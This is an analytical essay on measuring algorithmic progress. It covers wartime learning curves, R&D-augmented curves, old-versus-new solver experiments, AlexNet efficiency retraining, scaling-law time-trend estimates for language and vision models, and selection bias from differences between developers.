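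The war reduced the collinearity between cumulative output and time. Their correlation was between 0.59 and 0.86, depending on the dataset, which makes the standard error on b 1.2 to 1.9 times what it would be with no correlation, compared with seven times in the earlier AI example.

The equal split is still less certain than the table suggests. When Lafond and colleagues analysed levels of labour hours instead of monthly changes, the time trend shrank to about 0.4% a month and was no longer statistically significant. They prefer to use monthly changes, partly because errors in the levels persist from month to month. In the contract data, neither experience nor time has a significant effect when the regression includes both, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend.

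Output from before the war is another source of error. For aircraft, they estimated that American firms had made about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, and therefore credited each model with prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime production, even if it was a new design. Other assumptions often gave time a larger role, but its share stayed below about 70% unless the assumptions were implausible.

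Wartime research is harder to account for because Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product. Federal research grew very fast in the same years as production. If that research made weapons cheaper, the learning coefficient and the time trend each include some of its effect. They argue the distortion is probably small, since much military research aimed at better weapons, which often cost more.

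Factories also acquired a lot of new machinery. They cite an earlier study by Thompson, which found that poor data on capital had led economists to greatly overestimate learning in the construction of Liberty cargo ships. This matters most for the first dataset, where machines that replaced workers would reduce labour hours even if the total cost did not fall. They also cite a study by Mishina, which found that productivity at Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when production was scaled down, contrary to the general pattern in their own data.

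Demand also depended partly on cost. The government could choose the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and an efficient firm could hope for repeat orders. Lafond and colleagues reply that factories were running near full capacity, which left officials little room to pick the best producers.

The results apply most directly to mass production of fixed designs. Solar panels and AI models go through many designs, and some of the experience gained on one design may not carry over to the next. Frontier AI has also had no fall in production comparable to the wartime one.

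### Adding research spending

A time trend shows how much progress is unrelated to production but not where it comes from. Two-factor learning curves replace it with a measure of research:

cost = a·X^(−b)·K^(−c)

K is the stock of knowledge from past research and development (R&D), and c is the percentage fall in cost when that stock grows by 1%. Economists can't observe K, so they estimate it from R&D spending. In *Public R&D and Innovation*, Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003) assumed that spending adds to knowledge after two years and that 3% of the stock becomes obsolete each year.

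Applying the formula to wind farm costs in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, mainly in the 1990s, gives a fall of 5.4% with each doubling of installed capacity and 12.6% with each doubling of the knowledge stock. With only 34 observations, the second figure is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1% to 22%.

The two explanatory variables are often collinear because both are running totals of activities that tend to grow together. A government that wants more wind power may pay for research and subsidise turbines in the same years, and a growing market gives firms a reason to do more research. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that separating the two effects is more likely to improve forecasts if research budgets and production change differently over time. Klaassen and colleagues note that single-country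 estimates often have the wrong sign, so more research appears to raise costs.

Combining data from three countries provided some of the missing variation. British research spending fell so far in the 1990s that the estimated knowledge stock eventually shrank while capacity was still growing. But more than 95% of the turbines installed in Britain were imports, mostly from Denmark, so British research may have had little to do with their cost. The data also exclude private research, which by one global estimate was about 75% larger than public research. If private and public spending rose together, the estimated effect of public research is too high.

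*Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves* (Jamasb, 2007) included private research and used worldwide data for a dozen ways of generating electricity. Adding research, and in some cases allowing for the effect of cost on demand, reduced every estimate of learning from production. For onshore wind the learning rate fell from 15.7% to 13.1%, but for solar thermal power, which makes electricity from the sun's heat, it fell from 22.5% to 2.2%. A planner using the simple curve for solar thermal power would expect building more plants to reduce costs far more than it would.

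These figures depend partly on which results Jamasb judged acceptable. When the preferred model gave a coefficient that was insignificant or had the wrong sign, Jamasb used a simpler model, and dropped the time trend where it caused such problems. The plausible signs in the final results are therefore weak evidence that the method has separated the effect of production from that of research.

Keeping the time trend creates a different problem, because the trend can absorb the effect of R&D. According to Lafond and colleagues, *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves* (Söderholm and Sundqvist, 2007) found that this tended to happen when a regression included experience, R&D and time together. The learning coefficient stayed fairly stable, but the regression could no longer show how much of the remaining progress came from research.

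## Solvers and image classifiers: rerunning old software

Old software often still runs on new computers. This lets researchers change methods and equipment separately, which economists can't do with a wartime factory. With an old and a new version of each, there are four combinations to test:

- S₀₀ is the performance of old software on old hardware.
- S₁₀ is the performance of new software on old hardware.
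- S₀₁ is the performance of old software on new hardware.
- S₁₁ is the performance of new software on new hardware.

Better software adds S₁₀ − S₀₀ on the old machine and S₁₁ − S₀₁ on the new one. The difference between these two gains is the interaction:

interaction = S₁₁ − S₀₁ − S₁₀ + S₀₀

If it is zero, the contributions of software and hardware add up. The historical record usually contains only S₀₀ and S₁₁, because people mostly ran software on machines from the same period. The experiment measures the other two values.

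### The time leap

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested all four combinations on the satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs.

The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz processor, and the new one, from 2019, had a 3 GHz processor. Each solver attempted the same 200 problems on both computers, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

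| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 | 97 |
| Gain from software | 41 | 111 | |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new computer, by 94 to 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

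Replacing both software and hardware solves 138 more problems, while replacing only the software solves 41 more and replacing only the hardware solves 27 more. The other 70 problems, about half the total, required new solvers and a new computer together, so the interaction is larger than either separate gain. An analyst who upgrades the hardware first will credit software with 80% of the progress, and one who upgrades the software first will credit it with 30%. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, gives software 55%. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what would have happened if one of the two had not changed.

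The size of the interaction depends on how one scores the solvers. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves it, the four results are 87, 124, 124 and 198. Newer software alone adds 37 problems, as does newer hardware alone, and the two together add 111, so the interaction is a third of the total gain.

One likely reason for the interaction is that programmers write software for the computers they have. MapleSat19 solved the most problems of any solver on the 2019 computer (195) but the fewest of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it was tuned to modern hardware. The old solvers also gained different amounts from the 2019 computer. Siege went from 37 problems solved to 93, while Grasp went from 73 to 76.

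The choice of solvers affects the result. Fichte and colleagues left out several old solvers that did badly even on the new computer, such as SATO, which solved 19 problems there. Replacing siege with SATO would have cut the old solvers' average on that computer from 80 to 55 problems and made software look more important. Other choices made hardware look less important. The memory limit kept the new computer from using most of its extra memory, the solvers used only one processor core, and the problems had to be small enough for a machine from 1999.

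In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) checked whether the choice of problems could explain the progress in software. They ran 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 on one type of computer, using six sets of competition problems. Newer solvers generally did better on all six sets. Developers test new ideas on problems from past competitions, which could inflate the gains, but they are unlikely to have tuned recent solvers to the problems of 2002. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years, so a rate estimated from a short period could be far from the long-run average.

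### Problems that became solvable

A linear program is a problem of finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements, such as a factory's orders, when every cost and limit is proportional to the quantities involved. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured two decades of progress on both.

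Isolating the effect of hardware required code that had hardly changed. One component of CPLEX, a commercial solver, met this requirement because it took the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. According to slides by Koch and colleagues, the old version took an average of 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern desktop processor, making it about 20 times faster. The new version also took 56 seconds on the modern processor, confirming that the software had made no difference. When other work kept the rest of the modern processor busy, the time rose to 121 seconds and the speedup from hardware fell to a factor of about nine.

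To isolate the effect of software, Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on the modern machine and, for each problem, took the fastest old result and the fastest new one. Among problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day, the new solvers were on average about nine times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying these speed-ups by the hardware factor gives totals of about 180 and 1,000.

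The experiment has only three of the four combinations, because new solvers that need 64-bit processors won't run on the old computer. It therefore measures the software gain only on new hardware, where the gain was larger in the SAT experiment. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores, while most of the old code could use only one. So some of the 9 and the 50 may come from new software using extra cores, which are a hardware improvement.

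The interaction could also be negative. Mixed-integer solvers split a problem into many smaller ones, and most new methods are designed to reduce the number of pieces. Recent hardware has improved mainly by adding cores, which help a solver work on many pieces at once. The old solvers solved two of 339 problems without splitting and the new ones solved 25, which leaves less work to divide among extra cores. Koch and colleagues say hardware and algorithms have become, to some extent, less complementary.

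The average speed-ups leave out the problems that only the new solvers could solve. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection from 2017, the old solvers failed on 149 (62%) even with a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average.

We can't calculate a speed-up for problems that only the new solvers could solve, because the old solvers have no solution time to compare. Researchers often use the time limit as the time for the failed attempt, but then the speed-up depends on the limit. For the 2017 collection, Koch and colleagues got a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. They preferred to report the speed-up on problems that both old and new solvers solved and, separately, the number that only the new solvers could solve.

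Extra computing time was a poor substitute for better methods on the hard problems. The old solvers solved only 14 more problems in 24 hours than in two. The compute-equivalent gain on the remaining problems could be very large, but nobody has measured it.

Leaving out the newly solvable problems biases the figure of 50 downward as a measure of software progress. The figure is also biased upward, because developers had tuned the new solvers to the same public collections and because Koch and colleagues dropped many problems that the old solvers finished within ten seconds, on which later gains tend to be small.

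### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off a wave of interest in neural networks because it classified photographs much more accurately than earlier systems. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute later networks needed to match its accuracy. They counted arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so hardware speed didn't affect the results and they didn't need old computers.

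They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training images, and recorded when each first matched AlexNet's final accuracy. The target was 79.1% on a test that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The compute used was

compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

AlexNet needed 90 passes through the images at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images was the same, so the ratio of total operations is (90 × 0.77)/(4 × 0.39), or about 44. Most of the reduction came from the number of passes, which fell by a factor of 22, while the operations per image only halved.

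A 44-fold fall over seven years is about five and a half halvings, so algorithmic efficiency doubled roughly every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years, a common reading of Moore's law, would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the fall in compute would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the adjustments to the later networks shrank during training. This barely affected final accuracy but often changed measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They did little other tuning for early accuracy, so the later networks might have reached the target with even less compute.

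Fixing the target at an old level of performance also leaves out improvements above that level. VGG-11, from 2014, used 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so by this measure it was a step backwards. But it eventually reached 86.8%, compared with AlexNet's 79%. ResNet-50, from 2015, reached 92.8% but cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by only a factor of 2.2. Much of the purpose of these networks was to exceed AlexNet's accuracy, an improvement like that of the solvers that could handle previously unsolvable problems.

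The series also leaves out the contribution of AlexNet itself, because it starts with AlexNet and gives it an efficiency of one. Matching AlexNet with the methods of 2011 would have taken far more compute, if it was possible at all. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the first system to achieve a new capability may often represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more, but they base this on a rough argument and did not measure it.

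A higher accuracy target captures more of the missing progress but makes the starting point harder to define. Epoch AI points out that early networks might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to match the best modern ones, so the estimated gain can become arbitrarily large too. Hernandez and Brown tried ResNet-50's accuracy as a target and found that the compute needed fell tenfold over about four years, which means efficiency doubled every 17 months. This is encouragingly close to the 16 months measured from AlexNet, but the test started from ResNet-50, so it does not show how the gain over AlexNet would change with a higher target. Epoch AI later fitted a scaling law to about a hundred vision models and estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

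### Problem size and causes

SAT solving, mathematical programming and image recognition attracted a lot of research and made obvious progress, so they may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, took a broader sample by searching 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve 113 kinds of problem. They used formulas for the number of steps each algorithm takes in the worst case, so they did not have to run any software.

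Under these formulas, the gain depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old algorithm finds an item by checking all n entries in a list, and a new one takes log₂(n) steps because each step halves the number of entries left. The new algorithm needs about one fifteenth as many steps with 100 entries, and about one four-millionth as many with 100 million. The same discovery could therefore count as modest or enormous progress.

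| Problem size n | Median improvement per year | Share of problem types improving faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Nearly half of the problem types showed little or no improvement even at the largest size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Sherry and Thompson found no typical rate that a forecaster could apply across problems. In language models, too, the measured gain can vary with scale and with the older algorithm used for comparison.

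Worst-case formulas also miss the kind of progress Fichte and colleagues measured. All known SAT methods take exponentially many steps in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. The new solvers do better because they exploit structure in practical problems. Rerunning software captures this progress, but the result depends on which practical problems the researcher picks.

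Even a good measurement of how much software improved does not show which ideas caused the improvement. In mixed-integer solvers, one step that removes variables can let another step remove more, so the two together may achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Other features overlap, so switching one off reduces performance only slightly because the others partly compensate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the gains to decades of small improvements across many components rather than to any single technique.

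The experiments also cannot show what made the new ideas possible. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, calls it odd that algorithms and hardware have improved at roughly similar rates, since large companies develop hardware and many small groups develop algorithms. One possible explanation is that faster computers let researchers test more algorithms. If so, better hardware indirectly enabled new SAT solvers to solve some of the 41 extra problems on the 1999 computer, because their developers had used later machines to find and test the methods.

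## Image and language models: scaling laws fitted with a time trend

Hernandez and Brown had to retrain every network they compared, so they could compare only a few. Researchers can cover far more models by using published results. They record each model's performance, size, training data and date, and fit one formula to all the models. Separating ideas from inputs then depends on the formula and on how much the models happen to differ, because no experimenter set the compute used to train them.

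### From a scaling law to a doubling time

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. A well-known one for language models, published in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 5%, its loss is −ln(0.05), or about 3. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

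This formula has inputs but no ideas. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added ideas by multiplying N and D by exponentials in calendar time:

L = E + A/(N·e^(n·t))^α + B/(D·e^(d·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If n is 0.7, a model of a given size performs like one twice as large from a year earlier. The rate d does the same for data. Multiplying out the brackets gives

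L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−α·n·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β·d·t)

The regression estimates α and the product α·n, so the researcher has to divide the product by α to get n, and d is found the same way. Since training compute is about 6·N·D, effective compute is 6·N·D·e^((n+d)·t). If N and D stay constant, effective compute doubles every ln(2)/(n + d) years.

The preferred fit of Ho and colleagues has α = 0.083, α·n = −0.001, β = 0.030 and β·d = 0.038. This gives n = −0.01 and d = 1.27, which sum to about 1.25. Better methods alone therefore increase effective compute 3.5-fold a year, doubling it every 6.6 months.

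The division makes the result sensitive to estimation error, as it did in the simple model with a and b. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. With the other coefficients unchanged, the doubling time would be 4.4 months at the low end of that interval and 11 months at the high end.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had used the same approach for image classifiers. They predicted accuracy instead of loss, and used training compute in place of the number of parameters because it fitted better. Their formula is

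accuracy = σ(u)·σ(v)

u = constant + 0.159·t + 0.154·ln(compute)

v = constant + 0.019·t + 0.063·ln(images)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps each factor between zero and one. When accuracy is high, the error is approximately the sum of a compute term and a data term, as in the language formula. A year of better methods raises u by 0.159, which is as much as raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03. On these coefficients, effective compute doubles about every eight months.

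Fitting a formula avoids having to choose a performance threshold, a choice that can change the estimated halving time tenfold. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes the fitted rate as effectively an average over thresholds. But the method needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The two founding estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu refitted their formula to random resamples of the vision data and got an average doubling time of nine months for algorithmic efficiency, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year, with a range from 1.4-fold to eightfold.

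For language, Ho and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with losses measured on Wikipedia articles or on an older text collection called the Penn Treebank. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. The 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. They are sceptical of the fastest rates in this range.

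Many people know the narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, a nominal 95% interval from Ho and colleagues' preprint. The wider interval, from the version published at the NeurIPS conference, is the better guide. Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined results from different equations. The preprint's interval came from their preferred equation alone, whereas the published one pools 13 versions of the equation. In the published paper, the preferred equation alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, so a good part of the uncertainty is about which equation to use.

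Estimates differ partly because of how they count data that developers use more than once. The main estimate counts each token in the training set once. The median doubling time for the preferred equation falls to 3.0 months if repeated passes count in full, and to 3.4 months if they count with diminishing returns. Other changes matter less. For example, adding E, which the preferred equation leaves out because the data could not determine its value, gives 5.4 months.

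A more direct check gives slower progress. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that roughly matched the loss of an earlier one and compared their training compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a transformer model, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, another transformer, halved every 16.6 months. Both figures rest on few models and depend on the loss level chosen, so they are weak evidence against a halving time of eight months. They also fall within the published interval.

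The time trend also includes every unmeasured change that coincided with better algorithms. Ho and colleagues cannot separate better use of data from better data. They cite one test in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed amount of training data cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss L fell by about 0.4. Breaking words into smaller tokens can also cut perplexity by around 30% with the same network design.

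They reply that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, more than changes in testing practice could plausibly explain. This addresses how researchers test the models but not the quality of the training data. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements such as getting a model to reason step by step.

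### Dividing the credit

Both studies used the Shapley value to estimate how much of the total improvement came from algorithms, which a doubling time does not measure. As in the SAT example, this means averaging over the possible orders of change.

Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the loss by 10%. Over some period, developers use 1,000 times as much compute and their methods become ten times as efficient:

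| Loss | Old compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 4.00 | 2.92 |
| New methods | 3.60 | 2.62 |

New methods lower the loss by 0.40 if they change before compute does, and by about 0.30 if they change after it. The average is 0.35, which is 25% of the total fall of 1.38, and compute accounts for the other 75%. With three factors, there are six orders to average over.

The example also shows why a large efficiency gain can account for a small share of progress. If compute had risen only tenfold, the same improvement in methods would have accounted for half. The share due to algorithms can therefore fall even if new ideas come as fast as before.

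The table below gives some of the results as percentages of the improvement between pairs of models. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, process many tokens at once during training.

| Change of model | Algorithms | Compute (vision) or parameters (language) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 (vision) | 71 | 29 | none |
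| AlexNet to ViT-e (vision) | 42 | 44 | 15 |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L (vision) | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2012 RNN to 2016 LSTM (language) | 44 | 17 | 40 |
| 2012 RNN to GPT-3 (language) | 24 | 50 | 26 |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 (language) | 7 | 63 | 30 |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 (language) | 5 | 57 | 38 |

Across all their pairs, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25% to 70% of the improvement in vision to algorithms. Epoch AI, where both studies originated, summarises the vision result as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. For language, Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the improvement to algorithms and 60% to 95% to compute. The compute share includes the effect of extra data, because training on more tokens takes more operations.

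These shares may seem too low for language, given how fast efficiency rose. Ho and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth, yet their Shapley share is 24% between the 2012 RNN and GPT-3, and only 7% between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

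Part of the reason is that the compute used by particular models grew at different rates from the general trend. Another part is that almost all of the fitted progress is in the use of data, and loss falls very slowly as data increases. At d = 1.27, three years of progress multiply effective data by about 45, but this shrinks the scaling law's data term by only 11%. A 45-fold increase in parameters would shrink the parameter term by 27%.

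The formula for the doubling time treats both changes as a 45-fold rise in effective compute. That is exact only if developers divide their compute between parameters and data using the split that minimises the fitted loss. When Ho and colleagues imposed this split, they again got a doubling time of 6.1 months, but real models often used a different one. A forecaster therefore can't convert a Shapley share into a growth rate, or the reverse, without knowing which models were compared.

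In both fields, algorithms generally account for a smaller share of progress in pairs of models that start from a later model. Ho and colleagues think this happened mainly because compute began to grow faster, not because algorithmic progress slowed. When they allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change once, at a date between 2016 and 2020, the later rate was slightly higher for most choices of date. However, the test could easily miss a modest change.

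The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a fitted rate over nine years. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, though such a pair would be hard to find because early researchers were unlikely to have trained their models with enormous amounts of compute.

### Large and small models from the same year

As in the simple model, the split depends on comparing models of different sizes from the same year. Suppose a 2020 model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP has a loss of 4.0 and another from 2020, trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, has a loss of 3.2. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by 0.4. If a 2022 model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP has a loss of 3.6, two years of better methods lowered the loss as much as ten times the compute would have, so efficiency doubled about every seven months.

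The calculation assumes that the two 2020 models used equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the calculation gives the wrong result if developers with better methods also tend to choose either more or less compute.

Even without that problem, the data vary less than the size of the dataset suggests. Data on language models before 2017 are sparse, and developers often introduced better algorithms and larger models together. Epoch AI lists this overlap among the main limitations of the language study.

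About 80% of the language models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The preferred fit implies that loss falls roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.05), close to a scaling law from 2020, whereas Ho and colleagues put the exponent in the Chinchilla law at about −0.3. They suggest that the two laws have similar slopes over much of this compute range once all their terms are included, so it is hard to tell from these data which fits better.

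Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the formula, with a single term for compute in place of the separate terms for parameters and data. The estimated exponent on compute fell to 0.004, which implies that extra compute barely reduces loss, and the doubling time fell to between one and five months. They rejected this version as unrealistic, partly because it predicts the same loss for a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as for one with 10¹² of each. A forecaster who saw only the doubling time might have mistaken it for evidence of extraordinarily fast innovation.

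It is also hard to tell from the language data whether better methods saved parameters or data. Across resamples, higher estimates of progress in using parameters came with lower estimates of progress in using data, so their combined effect is much better determined than either one. The vision result was the opposite of the language result, with nearly all progress in the use of compute and no clear progress in the use of data. This may reflect a real difference between the fields, but the two formulas also divide the inputs differently.

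Very different sets of coefficients could also fit Erdil and Besiroglu's data about equally well. Without extra restrictions, about 5% of their resamples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. They therefore added prior distributions centred on zero, which penalise large coefficients. This made the estimates more stable, but the estimates then depended partly on the researchers' assumptions. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, and warn that their data are too poor to show whether it was constant.

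### A parallel shift or a steeper slope

Like the simple model, both formulas assume that better methods produce a sideways shift in the curve of loss against the logarithm of compute. An innovation might instead make the curve steeper.

For example, suppose an old design and a new one have the same loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.30 with the old design and 0.36 with the new one. The old design would need 1.6 times as much compute to match the new one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten times as much at 10²² FLOP, and about 40 times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers adopted the new design and then kept increasing compute, the new design's growing advantage would appear as continuing algorithmic progress in a formula with a time trend.

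Ho and colleagues give evidence that the gain from a new idea may depend on scale. They estimate that the Chinchilla scaling law, which changed how developers divided compute between parameters and data, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022. They note that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales.

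To see which kind of progress the data favour, they compared versions of the formula by leave-one-out cross-validation. This means fitting a formula to every model except one, predicting the loss of the missing model, and repeating the process for each model in turn. The table shows the average squared error for six versions, each at its best setting:

| Version of the formula | Prediction error |
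|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 0.063 |
| No progress over time, but separate slopes for transformers | 0.057 |
| Slopes change over time, with no shift | 0.051 |
| Parallel shift only (the preferred version) | 0.047 |
| Parallel shift, and slopes change over time | 0.046 |
| Parallel shift, and separate slopes for transformers | 0.044 |

The preferred version explains about 91% of the variation in loss among the held-out models (an R² of about 0.91). Ho and colleagues report that the three versions combining time with changing or separate slopes typically have an R² between 0.88 and 0.91. The two that also include a shift predict as well as the preferred version or slightly better, so the data barely distinguish a pure parallel shift from a shift combined with a change of slope.

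A high R² helps little in separating progress from ideas and progress from inputs. By the same arithmetic, a formula that assumed no algorithmic progress would still have an R² of about 0.88, because size, data and the choice of test text already explain most of the differences in loss. An average squared error of 0.047 also means that a typical prediction is off by about 0.22, roughly the effect of two years of algorithmic progress. That error is far larger than the 0.06 gap between the example's two designs at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gap reaches 0.30 at 10²² FLOP, but few developers trained old designs at that scale.

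Ho and colleagues conclude that changes in slope were negligible. The version in which only the slopes change did no better than the versions without progress in most settings, and only slightly better in the rest. When they allowed both slope changes and a parallel shift, the shift accounted for most of the progress.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tested only one way for slopes to change over time. They let each exponent rise in proportion to the logarithm of the year, with a coefficient of between about 0.001 and 0.01. If "year" means the calendar year, its logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the test let the exponents change by less than 0.0001, which is almost no change in slope. Giving transformers their own slopes is a more natural way to represent a new design, and the version that did so had the lowest error of the six.

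In their main estimate of what the transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues assumed that it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, which does not allow for a different slope. They estimated a reduction of 5.4%, equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute at 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval: 4.3 to 34.5), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. At 10²² FLOP the gain is 8.4-fold, so it hardly depends on scale, but the assumption largely ensures this result. Three of the other equations they tried gave notably larger gains.

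Training old and new designs at several scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* does, would measure the slopes directly. Newer work such as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates more recent rates of progress from test scores. Neither approach changes how much can be learned from the original datasets. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now describes existing estimates as incredibly uncertain, but still concludes that software progress is very fast.

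Forecasts of AI progress under slower compute growth depend heavily on whether ideas are modeled as shifting the scaling curve or steepening it. If the curve shifts sideways at the estimated rate, a developer whose training compute stops growing still gains the equivalent of multiplying its compute by 2.8 each year, as long as researchers keep finding ideas at the same pace. If much of the measured progress came from a few designs whose advantage grows with scale, that part of the progress would stop when compute stopped growing, even if discovery continued at the same pace.

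## Differences between developers and the bias they cause

A formula with a time trend assumes that all models from the same date have equally good methods. Whitfill points out that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year, or xAI having better ones than a university laboratory. Such differences bias the estimates if developers with better methods tend to use more compute and data than their rivals, or less. Otherwise, they only make the estimates noisier.

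### The missing variable

Whitfill simplifies the scaling law by keeping only its data term and adds a variable for the quality of each developer's methods:

L = B/(D·e^(d·t + q))^β

As before, L is the loss, D is the number of tokens in the training data, β is the exponent on data and d is the yearly rate at which better methods make data go further. The new variable, q, is how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the trend for the date. A developer with a q of 0.7 gets about twice as much out of each token as a typical one. Taking logarithms gives

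ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β·d·t − β·q

Researchers have figures for L, D and t but not for q, so they leave out the last term. The estimated effect of any measured variable that is correlated with q then includes some of q's effect, which economists call omitted-variable bias. This can't happen directly with time, because q is defined as a departure from the time trend, but it can happen with data.

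Suppose developers who use 1% more data than is usual for the date have methods that are k% better than usual. Suppose also that ln D rises by g a year. With a very large sample, the regression gives

estimated β = β·(1 + k)

estimated d = (d − k·g)/(1 + k)

and the error in d is

estimated d − d = −(d + g)·k/(1 + k)

Whitfill proves that this error has the opposite sign to k, assuming that datasets have grown over time, more data lowers the loss, methods have improved and k is above −1. If k is positive, extra data looks more valuable than it is because it usually comes with better methods. The regression then attributes too much of each year's improvement to data growth and too little to methods.

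For example, let d and g both be 1, so that better methods and larger datasets each multiply effective data by 2.7 a year:

| k | Estimated β, relative to its true value | Estimated d | Implied yearly gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.8-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.7-fold |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 5.3-fold |

Estimated β multiplied by the sum of estimated d and g is the same in every row. The regression therefore estimates the overall fall in loss correctly but divides it wrongly between ideas and inputs, much as Nordhaus's simple learning curve attributes progress from other sources to production.

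### Do better developers use more or less?

k could plausibly be positive or negative. Strong engineering teams may be good at both assembling large datasets and designing algorithms, which would make k positive. The tendency to give promising methods larger training runs would also make k positive. In these cases, the regression understates progress from ideas.

On the other hand, better methods reduce the need for scale. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's algorithms are good enough to beat xAI's best model with only a modest dataset. If Anthropic only wants the leading model, it has no reason to pay for more data. Then k is negative and the regression overstates progress from ideas.

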